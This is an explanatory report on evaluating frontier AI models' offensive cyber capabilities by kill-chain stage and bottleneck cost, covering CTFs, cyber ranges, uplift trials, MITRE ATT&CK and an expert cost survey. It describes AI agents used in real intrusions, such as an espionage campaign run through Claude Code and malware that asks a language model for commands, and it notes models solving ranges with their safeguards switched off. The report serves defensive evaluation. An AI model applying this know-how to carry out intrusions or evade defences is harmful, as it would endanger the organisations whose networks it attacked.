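# Evaluating the Offensive Cyber Capabilities of Frontier AI by Attack Stage and Bottleneck Skill

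## Background: cyberattacks and the testing of AI models

Offensive cyber evaluation tests AI models for the skills people use to break into computer systems. The models are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer or continue the text they receive. A model that can help a programmer repair a faulty web server may also help an intruder break into one. Developers and government institutes therefore test the most advanced models, known as frontier models, often before release, to decide what safeguards a model needs and to warn network defenders. A stage-based evaluation divides an attack into successive phases, identifies those that take attackers the most effort, and tests models on the skills those phases require.

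*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, presents a framework of this kind built around 50 test challenges. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular, which runs simulations to test what models could do in an attacker's hands, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models, test their own systems and are also clients of Irregular, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that began work in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

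### An attack in outline

Pellow Optics is a fictional company of 200 people that makes microscope lenses. An intruder wants the designs of a lens the company has not yet announced.

The intruder starts by reading public material: the company's website, its job advertisements and the list of its internet-facing machines. One of those machines, a server that staff use to work from home, has a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and controls as well as in its software. The intruder gains a foothold on the server with an exploit, the code or sequence of inputs that makes use of the weakness.

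Pellow could have prevented this by installing a repair, or patch, that the software's maker had published two months earlier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about. A zero-day is worse because no patch can exist for it. Finding one can take an expert months.

Next the intruder installs malware (software written to do harm) that keeps a way into the server open. The lens designs are on another machine, and to reach it the intruder needs credentials, the passwords or keys that people and programs use to prove their identity. Credentials give the intruder an account's privileges, meaning whatever that account has permission to do. A lens designer's account can open design files, while an administrator's account can change the settings on every computer in the company. The intruder finds one employee's password,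 works up from there to an administrator's account, copies the designs and leaves.

Two defences might have stopped the theft after the first break-in. Endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks suspicious activity on a computer, might have caught the malware as it arrived. A security operations team watches the whole network, usually from a security operations centre (SOC). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC (ITSAP.00.500)* describes a SOC as bringing together engineers, analysts and threat hunters. The team's main tool collects activity records from many machines, compares them against rules and raises alerts, which the analysts sort by urgency. An analyst might have questioned a lens designer's login to the accounts server at three in the morning. The NCSC notes that the tools can be expensive, and a company of Pellow's size could easily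 have endpoint protection but no one watching the network.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and gives back text, so it cannot log in to Pellow's server. It becomes an agent when a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the tools' output to the model.

The loop that Rodriguez and colleagues used is a simple example. A controller program gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for using a shell, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The model writes a command, and the controller runs it on the practice machine and sends back the output. The model reads the output and writes another command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or uses up its turns, which these tests limited to 30, with one command per turn.

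Many newer tests instead set a token budget, which caps how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a fragment of a word. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on its easier puzzles, 50 million on its harder ones and up to 100 million on a simulated network, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On AISI's hardest simulated network, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is probably less than a day's pay for a skilled human tester.

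How far a model gets depends partly on its token budget. Models on AISI's earlier network were still advancing as they approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected them to get further with more. A model that fails within its budget might therefore succeed with a larger one.

The scaffold also affects a model's score. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an untuned scaffold needed. Any published score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, so two evaluators can report different figures for the same model and both be correct.

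### Five kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the simplest way to test a model. Evaluators ask about attack methods and security concepts, either in multiple-choice form or as open questions that a second language model marks. These tests are easy to run on many models. However, it is hard to write questions whose answers a model could not have memorised from its training text, and a model that can describe a technique may still be unable to carry it out. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from AISI said the institute went almost directly to practical challenges, partly because evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release.

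Those practical challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs. A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle that contains a secret string of text, called the flag. Producing the flag solves the puzzle, so a program can do the scoring. A CTF may involve exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking a weak encryption scheme, or reverse engineering a program, which means working out what it does without seeing its source code. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from less than a year for an apprentice-level task to ten years or more for most expert-level ones. It gives a model several attempts at each puzzle and reports the average success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed.

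A CTF isolates one skill, which makes the score easy to read but leaves out most of an attack. A puzzle about writing an exploit ends when the exploit works, but at that point Pellow's intruder still had most of the attack left to carry out.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a long attack without harming anyone. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of several types of test, includes ranges to measure whether an agent can combine scanning, exploitation and movement between machines in one campaign. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first survey of a corporate network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Counting the completed steps gives partial credit to a model that stalls partway. However, The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty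 for setting off alarms.

AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted path (a route to the goal that the designers deliberately built in). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy ran endpoint protection but, like Pellow, had no security operations team.

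Trials with human users, also called uplift studies, compare what people can do with and without a model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early one, in which 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, spent an hour on a hacking exercise using a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different exercise using the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

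A randomised trial avoids that problem. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one for AISI at the research institute RAND, with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI tools. The differences between the groups in completing a whole attack were generally too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Refusals from the models also slowed down half of the participants with AI access.

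Those participants used the models of 2025 as chatbots, asking questions and doing the work themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour with little human help, and the whole set cost less than $20. The two results are compatible because the trial measured people with an assistant, while the retest measured an agent working almost alone. But the retest shows how quickly a human trial can go out of date. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published it in May.

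Expert forecasts try to convert test scores into estimates of risk. Most follow some version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, receive anonymised feedback and then answer again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cases including ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert estimates ten uncertain quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a benchmark task representing each level. Each of the 50 estimates includes a best guess, a range and a written reason, and the process takes weeks or months. To reduce the labour, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses language models to simulate an expert panel. Unlike the other tests, a forecast gives decision-makers a figure for risk, but that figure depends on the experts' judgement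 of how a benchmark task relates to a real attack.

### The gap between a score and a decision

If Pellow's head of IT hears that a new model solves nine out of ten reverse-engineering puzzles, it is not obvious what she should do. Rodriguez and colleagues use this skill as their example, noting that a high score on a reverse-engineering CTF does not mean a defender should buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite the incident response plan. Pellow lost its designs because of a missing patch, a stolen password and an unwatched network, and the score has no clear bearing on any of these.

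The model's developer has a similar difficulty. How much a skill helps an attacker depends on how hard that part of the attack already was, so two models might have the same average score but save an intruder very different amounts of work. A model that can write an exploit for Pellow's server saves very little if a working one is already on the internet. A model that can move through the network unnoticed would save a great deal if Pellow had an alert security team.

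In 2026, Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. The benchmark scores cannot settle the disagreement, because two models may tie when the tests are too easy to separate them, a problem that AISI expects in any environment without defences. The lack of a catastrophe in the months after a launch may also be partly due to safeguards, or to attackers being slow to change their habits.

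Harder tests narrow the gap but do not close it. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He also cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised patching within hours, reducing what faces the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and monitoring continuously. Pellow already needed all of these measures before the test, and a company that cannot afford them all still has to guess which to take first.

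Rodriguez and colleagues say the missing information is which parts of an attack take a lot of resources now, and how much a given model would reduce the resources needed. With that information, a defender could see where an existing obstacle is about to weaken, and a developer could judge whether a score matters. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, describe the practical aim as working out which defences are necessary, and in what order, before attackers can use AI for sophisticated attacks. Based on their trial with human users, Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little help from AI could lead fairly quickly to more successful attacks.

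## Dividing an attack into stages

To find which parts of an attack take the most resources, an evaluator first needs a list of the parts. Rodriguez and colleagues built theirs from two tools that network defenders already used. The cyber kill chain, from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages in a fixed order. MITRE ATT&CK, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods that doesn't put them in a fixed order.

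### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* for defenders who repeatedly faced the same skilled intruders, known as advanced persistent threats (APTs). Defenders usually responded only after a break-in, which Hutchins and his colleagues thought was too late. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the effects of a strike. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

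Their paper describes a real case from 3 March 2009, when five people on Lockheed Martin's network received an email that appeared to come from an employee of an aerospace institute. The email was a call for committee nominations, with a form attached.

| Stage | What the attacker does | The email of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | The attackers picked five recipients and copied a genuine form from the institute's website |
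| Weaponisation | Combines an exploit with malware in a form that can reach the target | They built a PDF that held the exploit, the malware and the genuine form |
| Delivery | Sends it to the target | They emailed the PDF from a webmail account |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Opening the PDF would have triggered a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had not yet patched |
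| Installation | Leaves a backdoor, which is a hidden way back in | The PDF would have installed a program disguised as part of Internet Explorer |
| Command and control | Opens a channel between the victim's machine and the attacker | The program would have reported to an outside server through ordinary web requests |
| Actions on objectives | Pursues the original goal, typically stealing data | The attackers never got this far |

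A similar email arrived the next day. On 23 March the attackers returned with a PowerPoint file and a zero-day exploit. They changed the sender, recipients and bait, but reused the backdoor and an internet address from the second attempt. The defenders recognised these and stopped the email on delivery, although nobody outside the attackers' group had seen the exploit before. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that one effective defence at any stage is enough to stop an attack, and that attackers who reuse their tools give defenders more chances to stop them.

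The same reasoning helps evaluators. If every stage has to succeed, a model that writes excellent exploits is of little use to an attacker who cannot deliver them or keep a connection open afterwards. Seven stages are also few enough for experts to estimate and compare the cost of each.

The drawback is that the stages are very uneven. Six of the seven cover the attack up to the point where the attacker controls a first machine. Everything Pellow's intruder did after that, from finding a password to copying the lens designs, falls under the seventh, actions on objectives. A single score for that stage would not show whether a model was good at finding passwords but poor at moving between machines.

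### The ATT&CK catalogue

MITRE built ATT&CK partly because existing kill chain concepts were, according to its *ATT&CK 101*, "too high-level to relate behaviors to defenses". *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) sets out the design, which has two main levels. A tactic is a goal, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out of the network). A technique is a method that attackers have used to reach that goal. The March 2009 email is an example of spearphishing attachment, a technique that belongs to the initial access tactic.

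The part of the ATT&CK catalogue that covers company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The tactics have no set order, and an intrusion may not include all of them, because attackers change their goals along the way. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK as complementary to the kill chain but more detailed.

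That detail helps with writing tests, because a technique is often small enough to turn into one exercise, whereas "actions on objectives" is not. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), an early set of tests for AI agents, bases one challenge on a single ATT&CK technique, taking over a remote session that somebody else has opened. The technique belongs to lateral movement, the tactic of moving from one machine to another. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the challenge and found the flag.

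Evaluators can also use the catalogue to find techniques that none of their tests cover. However, coverage does not measure danger, because ATT&CK gives a technique one entry whether it takes an attacker ten minutes or several months. Evaluators have to estimate that effort separately, which is easier to do for seven stages than for 227 techniques.

### What Google DeepMind sorted into stages

Rodriguez and colleagues grouped individual attack techniques by stage of the kill chain. Active scanning, for example, in which an attacker probes a network to see what is there, comes under reconnaissance. Protocol tunnelling, which hides one kind of network traffic inside another, comes under command and control.

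They then looked at what attackers already wanted from AI. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawn from the activity of known APT groups from over 20 countries on Gemini, Google's own model. Sorted by stage, the attempts included:

- **Reconnaissance:** researching published vulnerabilities, and looking up a target organisation's staff
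- **Weaponisation:** adding encryption to malware, and inventing company profiles
- **Delivery and exploitation**, which share one entry: making fraudulent business emails more persuasive
- **Installation:** adding a plug-in to the Outlook email program without the user noticing
- **Command and control:** writing code to read a computer's activity records remotely
- **Actions on objectives:** picking out sensitive documents from a large store of files

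These records are good evidence of what attackers ask AI for but weaker evidence of what it gives them, since an attempt may have failed or Gemini may have refused. They also leave out groups that Google had not identified and attackers' use of other companies' models. The breakdown by stage gives examples without totals, so it does not show whether attackers sought more help with malware or with stealing data.

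Some of the sorting is also debatable. Reverse engineering a target's endpoint protection appears under reconnaissance and again under delivery and exploitation. Brainstorming a public relations campaign appears under weaponisation. Anyone who repeated the exercise would probably assign some of the attempts to different stages, which would change the count for each stage.

### Seven types of attack

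To choose which attacks to study, Rodriguez and colleagues then combined the Gemini records with a list of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and with reports from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. They selected attack types by how common and damaging they are and how likely they are to benefit from AI. The benefit could be capability uplift, where AI lets an attacker do something they couldn't do before, or throughput uplift, where it lets them do more of the same or do it faster.

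The team chose these attacks partly because AI was likely to help with them, which makes sense if the aim is early warning. But this selection means the attacks cannot show how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

| Attack type | What happens | What the name refers to | An incident the team lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A deceptive message gets someone to open a file or hand over a password | A way in | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
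| Malware | Harmful software runs on the victim's machines | A tool | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | The attacker overwhelms a service until it stops working | A goal | Dyn, 2016 |
| Man-in-the-middle | The attacker secretly intercepts traffic between two parties | A method | Superfish, 2015 |
| SQL injection | A website passes an attacker's input to its database as a command | A single kind of flaw | Heartland Payment Systems, 2008 |
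| Zero-day attack | The attacker exploits a vulnerability the software's maker does not know about | Who knows about the flaw | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's code in other visitors' browsers | A single kind of flaw | Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

The types in this list mix goals, methods and individual flaws, as the column on what each name refers to shows, so one attack can belong to several types. The PowerPoint email that Lockheed Martin received was phishing, malware and a zero-day attack. The team's own examples overlap too. They list a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, although their malware type includes ransomware. SQL injection, man-in-the-middle and cross-site scripting are listed as whole attacks but appear again as techniques within a single stage.

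Rodriguez and colleagues compare their seven attack types to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Overlap between the types matters more in such a basket than in a checklist of what to test, because an average can count the same improvement more than once. If a model became much better at finding unknown flaws in websites, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and zero-day attacks might all look easier, and an average over the seven types would count that improvement three times.

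Not all seven attack types divide neatly into the seven stages, either. Someone who floods Pellow's website with traffic does not need to install anything on Pellow's machines. The obstacles the team lists for denial of service, which include generating enough traffic, getting past filters and staying anonymous, do not correspond to particular stages of the kill chain. The team's initial list of obstacles and its chart of possible cost reductions both omit cross-site scripting and cover only the other six types.

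The seven types are useful as a checklist of threats, but they aren't comparable units. Complete historical attacks would be better units, since each has its own goal, methods and flaws and needs counting only once. Rodriguez and colleagues used thirteen such attacks for their expert cost survey.

### OCCULT: sorting by tactic and by use

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), from a MITRE project that began in spring 2024, organises tests by the attacker's tactic and by how the attacker uses the model. For instance, the model might answer a human operator's questions or carry out the operation itself as an agent.

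They tried the approach on three benchmarks. One is a set of multiple-choice tests about attackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first model the team tested to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The team also ran models as agents in CyberLayer, a simulated network, where models from Meta's Llama family and Mistral's Mixtral family did markedly better than earlier ones. Dotter said CyberLayer gives the same responses as a real terminal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. The researchers can therefore record which commands a model tries, how it adapts and how visible its activity would be to defenders. These records are more informative than the multiple-choice score, which measures only knowledge.

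Attack stages don't show how a model is used, so sorting by use adds information. RAND's chatbot trial and the later retest with Claude Code used the same challenges, and therefore covered the same attack stages, but their results were very different. If an evaluation records only the stage, readers can't tell how much of such a difference is due to a newer model and how much to a new way of using it. Rodriguez and colleagues tested their model only as an agent.

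However, a grid of tactics and uses does not show which squares matter most. To judge that, an evaluator still needs to know how many resources each part of an attack requires. The two approaches would work well together. The evaluator could first find the stages that require the most resources, then test the model on each one as both an adviser and an agent.

### Attacks that do not follow the order

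The intruder at Pellow broke into one server and then had to do reconnaissance again to find the lens designs. The kill chain allows for this, since Hutchins and colleagues note that an intruder may want the first machine only as a stepping stone to others. ATT&CK has separate tactics for the two searches, reconnaissance before the break-in and discovery after it. For an evaluator, a stage therefore works better as a kind of task than as a point in time. A cost estimate has to include every time the attacker does that task, or it will underestimate the cost of reconnaissance.

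Stolen credentials are harder to place in the kill chain. If the intruder had bought an employee's password, they could have logged in to the server for home working with no exploit and possibly no malware. The kill chain's definition of exploitation includes tricking a user, so it could cover a password obtained by phishing, but a purchased one has no obvious place. Rodriguez and colleagues put the use of valid accounts under weaponisation, which is odd because there is no weapon to build. ATT&CK simply lists the use of valid accounts as a technique.

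This case also limits the claim that one good defence breaks the chain. Even if Pellow had patched its server on the day the patch came out, an intruder with a working password could still have got in. A defence stops an attack only at a stage the attacker cannot avoid. Similarly, a model that makes exploits easier to develop does not help an attacker who was never going to use one. The simplest remedy is to treat a stage as requiring no effort in some attacks and keep the rest of the chain.

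An insider attack involves even fewer stages of the kill chain. A lens designer who copies files she has permission to open performs only the last stage. AI might help her find the most valuable files or avoid attracting attention, but she wouldn't need most of the skills in a stage-based evaluation. Hutchins and colleagues cite stage models of insider crime as separate work by other researchers. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise has a project to document how insiders operate. It seems better to treat insider attacks as a separate type than to stretch the kill chain to include them.

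An attack is hardest to divide into stages when an AI agent works on several at once. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to carry out much of the operation. The agent scanned networks, exploited a flaw, collected credentials and used them to reach further systems, while a person set the overall direction and ordered the final download of data.

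An agent must still go through the stages in order on any one machine, because it cannot install a backdoor before it gets in, but across fifty machines it could be at every stage at once. It also carries what it learned in one stage into the next without briefing a colleague. Adding up separate costs for each stage would miss that saving, and testing each stage separately would not show whether a model can link them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly criticizes benchmarks built from isolated tasks for missing how one step in a real campaign depends on another.

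AI can also move work from one stage to another. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025, contained written descriptions of tasks instead of the usual harmful code. Once on a victim's machine, it sent these descriptions to a language model and ran the commands the model returned, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Part of the kill chain's weaponisation stage therefore happened after delivery. Gianpaolo Russo, one of the researchers behind OCCULT, expects future attacks to use groups of agents that each make their own decisions and do not depend on a single communications path. Defenders who now look for infected machines contacting their controller would then have less to find.

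### Whether the stages will stay current

The kill chain, ATT&CK and the seven attack types are all based on attacks that people planned, and people avoid plans that would take too much labour. An AI agent could read every document on every machine it reached, or research each of 10,000 small companies as carefully as a human intruder researches one. If nobody has attacked that way before, these catalogues will not include the method, and evaluators who rely on them will not test for it.

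The best available evidence partly supports the objection. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and identified 13,873 separate actions, all of which matched existing ATT&CK categories. But ATT&CK had no category for the behaviour that made the espionage campaign stand out, which was an agent linking the actions together and deciding what to do next. The campaign used 30 techniques, and several attackers whom Anthropic rated as low-risk used more.

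So far, AI seems to have changed how attackers organise their work more than the individual actions they take. However, the perfect match between actions and categories is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map the activity to ATT&CK. This could have excluded attackers who did something unfamiliar.

Rodriguez and colleagues reply that they will keep updating their attack chains as real-world misuse and the models develop. ATT&CK shows that this kind of maintenance is feasible. In April, MITRE split the defence evasion tactic into two, stealth and defence impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers hiding from security tools that are still running, and defence impairment covers disabling or tampering with them, as the security company Positive Technologies explains in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix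 v19 update* (2026). In October, MITRE added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

Updating the categories makes results harder to compare over time. An evaluator who scored a model on defence evasion in March 2026 cannot treat that score as a result for stealth, since some of the tests may have involved switching off security tools. To compare old and new models properly, the evaluator would have to sort the old tests into the new categories or run them again.

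Updates based on real attacks also arrive late. Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in November 2025, and in June 2026 Guru and colleagues were still asking for categories to describe agents acting on their own. MITRE's October additions were techniques, and the number of tactics stayed at 15. A year's delay may be acceptable in a catalogue of past attacks, but it is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to know what a model can do before releasing it.

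Developers can look for new attack sequences before criminals use them. They can give a model a goal on a simulated network, let it choose its own route and record what it does. AISI's Zero Energy range, which has no planted path, already allows this. If a model reaches the goal by a sequence of steps that no human attacker has used, evaluators can add that sequence to their set of attacks.

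## Finding the bottleneck stages

The usual advice for evaluators is to test the bottlenecks first, meaning the attack stages that hold attackers back most. But researchers use "bottleneck" to mean several things, and an evaluator who picks the wrong meaning could spend months testing a skill that makes little difference to attackers.

### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

Rodriguez and colleagues define "bottleneck" in two ways in the same paper. In their framework, it is a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles, which gives defenders a better chance to disrupt the attack. In their survey of experts, it is any stage that takes at least 10% of the resources needed for the whole attack.

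Others define bottlenecks differently. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes them as the steps that are the biggest obstacles to attackers, and suggests that developers focus on preventing their models from helping with those steps. Aguirre and colleagues use the word for tasks where a little help could soon lead to more successful attacks.

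Between them, these descriptions cover four ideas:

- the costliest stage, which takes the most time and money
- the stage that needs the rarest skill, which most would-be attackers lack
- the stage that limits volume, meaning how many attacks a group can carry out
- the stage where defenders can best intervene

A single stage may be all four, but it need not be. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) estimates the cost of attacking a ship's electronic chart system, which shows the crew where the ship is. An attacker who falsified the position could cause a collision. The example system had no network connection, so the attacker would have to get onto the bridge or bribe someone who worked there. The attacker would also need a version of the system to study, which might be a fairly cheap software simulation or hardware costing $10,000 to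 $30,000.

Suppose the attacker buys a $30,000 unit and each bribe costs $5,000. Reconnaissance is then the most expensive stage of the first attack. Weaponisation probably requires the rarest skill, writing malware that moves the ship on the chart without the crew noticing. Delivery limits the number of ships, because the attacker can reuse the unit and the malware but has to pay a new bribe for each ship. The crew's best chance to intervene might come at the last stage, when they can compare the chart with the radar and the view from the bridge.

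An AI model that could write the malware would let less skilled people attempt this attack. It would do little to lower the price of the unit, and it could not carry anything onto the ship. Haga and colleagues consider the missing network connection the main protection because it makes delivery difficult. A shipowner who connected the system to the internet for chart updates would weaken that protection even if AI did not advance.

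The right meaning of "bottleneck" depends on the decision. A developer worried about novices should look for the rarest skill, while a company like Pellow mainly needs to know where it can afford to stop an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues try to cover several meanings at once by counting the time, labour and specialist knowledge an attack takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. However, their survey measured only days of labour and money, which are the easiest to put into numbers.

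### The first list of bottlenecks

Before the survey, Rodriguez and colleagues used Mandiant's threat intelligence to draw up a list of candidates covering six types of attack. Mandiant's records break real attacks down into phases, with timelines. The company gathers them by helping organisations recover from breaches, monitoring clients' networks and researching particular groups of attackers.

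| Attack type | Bottlenecks on the first list |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Researching the target; creating the malicious file or link; getting it to the target |
| Malware | Writing it; evading detection; delivering it; keeping it on the machine; communicating with it covertly |
| Denial of service | Generating enough traffic; getting past filters; keeping the attack going; staying anonymous |
| Man-in-the-middle | Getting into position on the network; intercepting and decrypting traffic; analysing it in real time; altering it unnoticed; staying hidden |
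| SQL injection | Finding a vulnerable input; writing a command that gets past the website's checks; getting past its firewall; exploiting more complex flaws; automating the work |
| Zero-day attack | Finding the flaw; writing a reliable exploit; attacking before a patch appears; keeping the flaw secret; choosing targets |

The list has 27 entries but does not indicate their size, so it does not help much with setting priorities. The three entries for phishing cover almost everything an attacker does before the victim opens the message. Rodriguez and colleagues also predict, but do not measure, how AI might help with each type of attack, for instance by tailoring phishing messages to individuals or searching large amounts of code for unknown flaws.

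The list is more useful for showing which obstacles recur. In every attack type except phishing, at least one entry involves getting past a defence or avoiding detection. The kill chain has no stage for evasion, because attackers may have to hide at any point from delivery onwards. A survey that estimates the cost of each stage will divide the cost of evasion among several of them, so evasion could be a large part of the total without making any single stage look expensive.

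### Putting a price on each stage

Rodriguez and colleagues needed costs to compare the stages. They followed Haga and colleagues in dividing an attack into phases to make its cost easier to estimate, and in asking for a range of costs instead of a single figure.

Haga and colleagues built on older work. In 1998 Catherine Meadows divided attacks into stages and coloured each one by its assumed difficulty. A year later Bruce Schneier published his attack trees, diagrams that show alternative ways to reach a goal and the cost of each, so that an analyst can find the cheapest. Haga and colleagues combined this kind of tree with the kill chain to assess threats to new technology, which has few past incidents to learn from.

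In their model, an analyst lists every resource the attacker needs at each of the seven stages. A resource might be a skill, a piece of hardware, a commercial program, an email address or an action such as bribing an employee. The attacker needs all of these resources but can usually get each one in several ways. The analyst gives each alternative a price range and a confidence value from 0 to 1, where 1 means there is exhaustive evidence for the price.

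The analyst finds the lowest possible cost of the attack by adding up the lowest price of each resource's cheapest alternative. The highest possible cost is the sum of the highest price of each resource's most expensive alternative. To find the overall confidence, the analyst averages the confidence values of each resource's alternatives, then multiplies those averages together. Ten resources with an average confidence of 0.8 each would give an overall confidence of about 0.11.

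Haga and colleagues defend this steep fall by arguing that an estimate is less certain when an attack needs more resources. But an analyst who split one resource into two to add detail would also lower the overall confidence, even though the attack was the same. The value is therefore best used to compare attacks that the same analyst has modelled in similar detail, and Haga and colleagues see comparison as its main benefit.

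Eight security professionals tried an early version of the tool. Seven said the main difficulty was telling a resource from an alternative way to get it, although this became easier with practice. All eight thought that setting out the required resources would make people more aware of the threat. Haga and colleagues recommend the method for specific attacks and advise against it when an attacker could choose among many different kinds of route.

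### Google DeepMind's expert survey

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the cost approach to thirteen historical attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They left out attacks from before 2010 so that the defences would be reasonably modern.

Two of the thirteen were attacks on critical infrastructure: Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Three were destructive or ransomware attacks: WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. The four espionage cases were SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft and the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. The other four were data breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.

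Ten offensive security experts from Google each received two cases, with a detailed description of what the attacker did and achieved in every phase. They estimated what a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI tools. For each phase, they gave one range for days of labour and another for direct expenses such as hardware, and rated their confidence in each estimate as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the results would not simply include the original attacker's mistakes.

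This produced two estimates for seven cases and one estimate for six. In the peer review that followed, experts who had estimated the same case read each other's figures and reasoning and could revise their own. For cases with only one estimate, a second expert commented anonymously.

Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the labour into dollars at $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the total. They counted any phase with at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

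| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
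| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponisation was a bottleneck in more attacks than any other stage and had by far the largest share of the cost. A salary of $500,000 is $2,000 a day over 250 working days a year. If the $206,700 for weaponisation was all labour, the stage would take one expert about 103 working days, or roughly five months.

Every stage was a bottleneck in at least two of the attacks, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that bottlenecks can occur anywhere in the kill chain. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in the major data breaches than in the other attacks. An evaluator who skipped installation because of its 3.20% average would miss the attacks where it was a bottleneck.

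The 10% threshold for calling a stage a bottleneck is fairly low. If an attack's cost were split equally among the seven stages, each would account for about 14% and count as a bottleneck. The survey's counts add up to 34 bottlenecks, or between two and three per attack. The threshold works well for setting aside cheap stages, but cost shares are a better guide to which of the remaining stages to test first.

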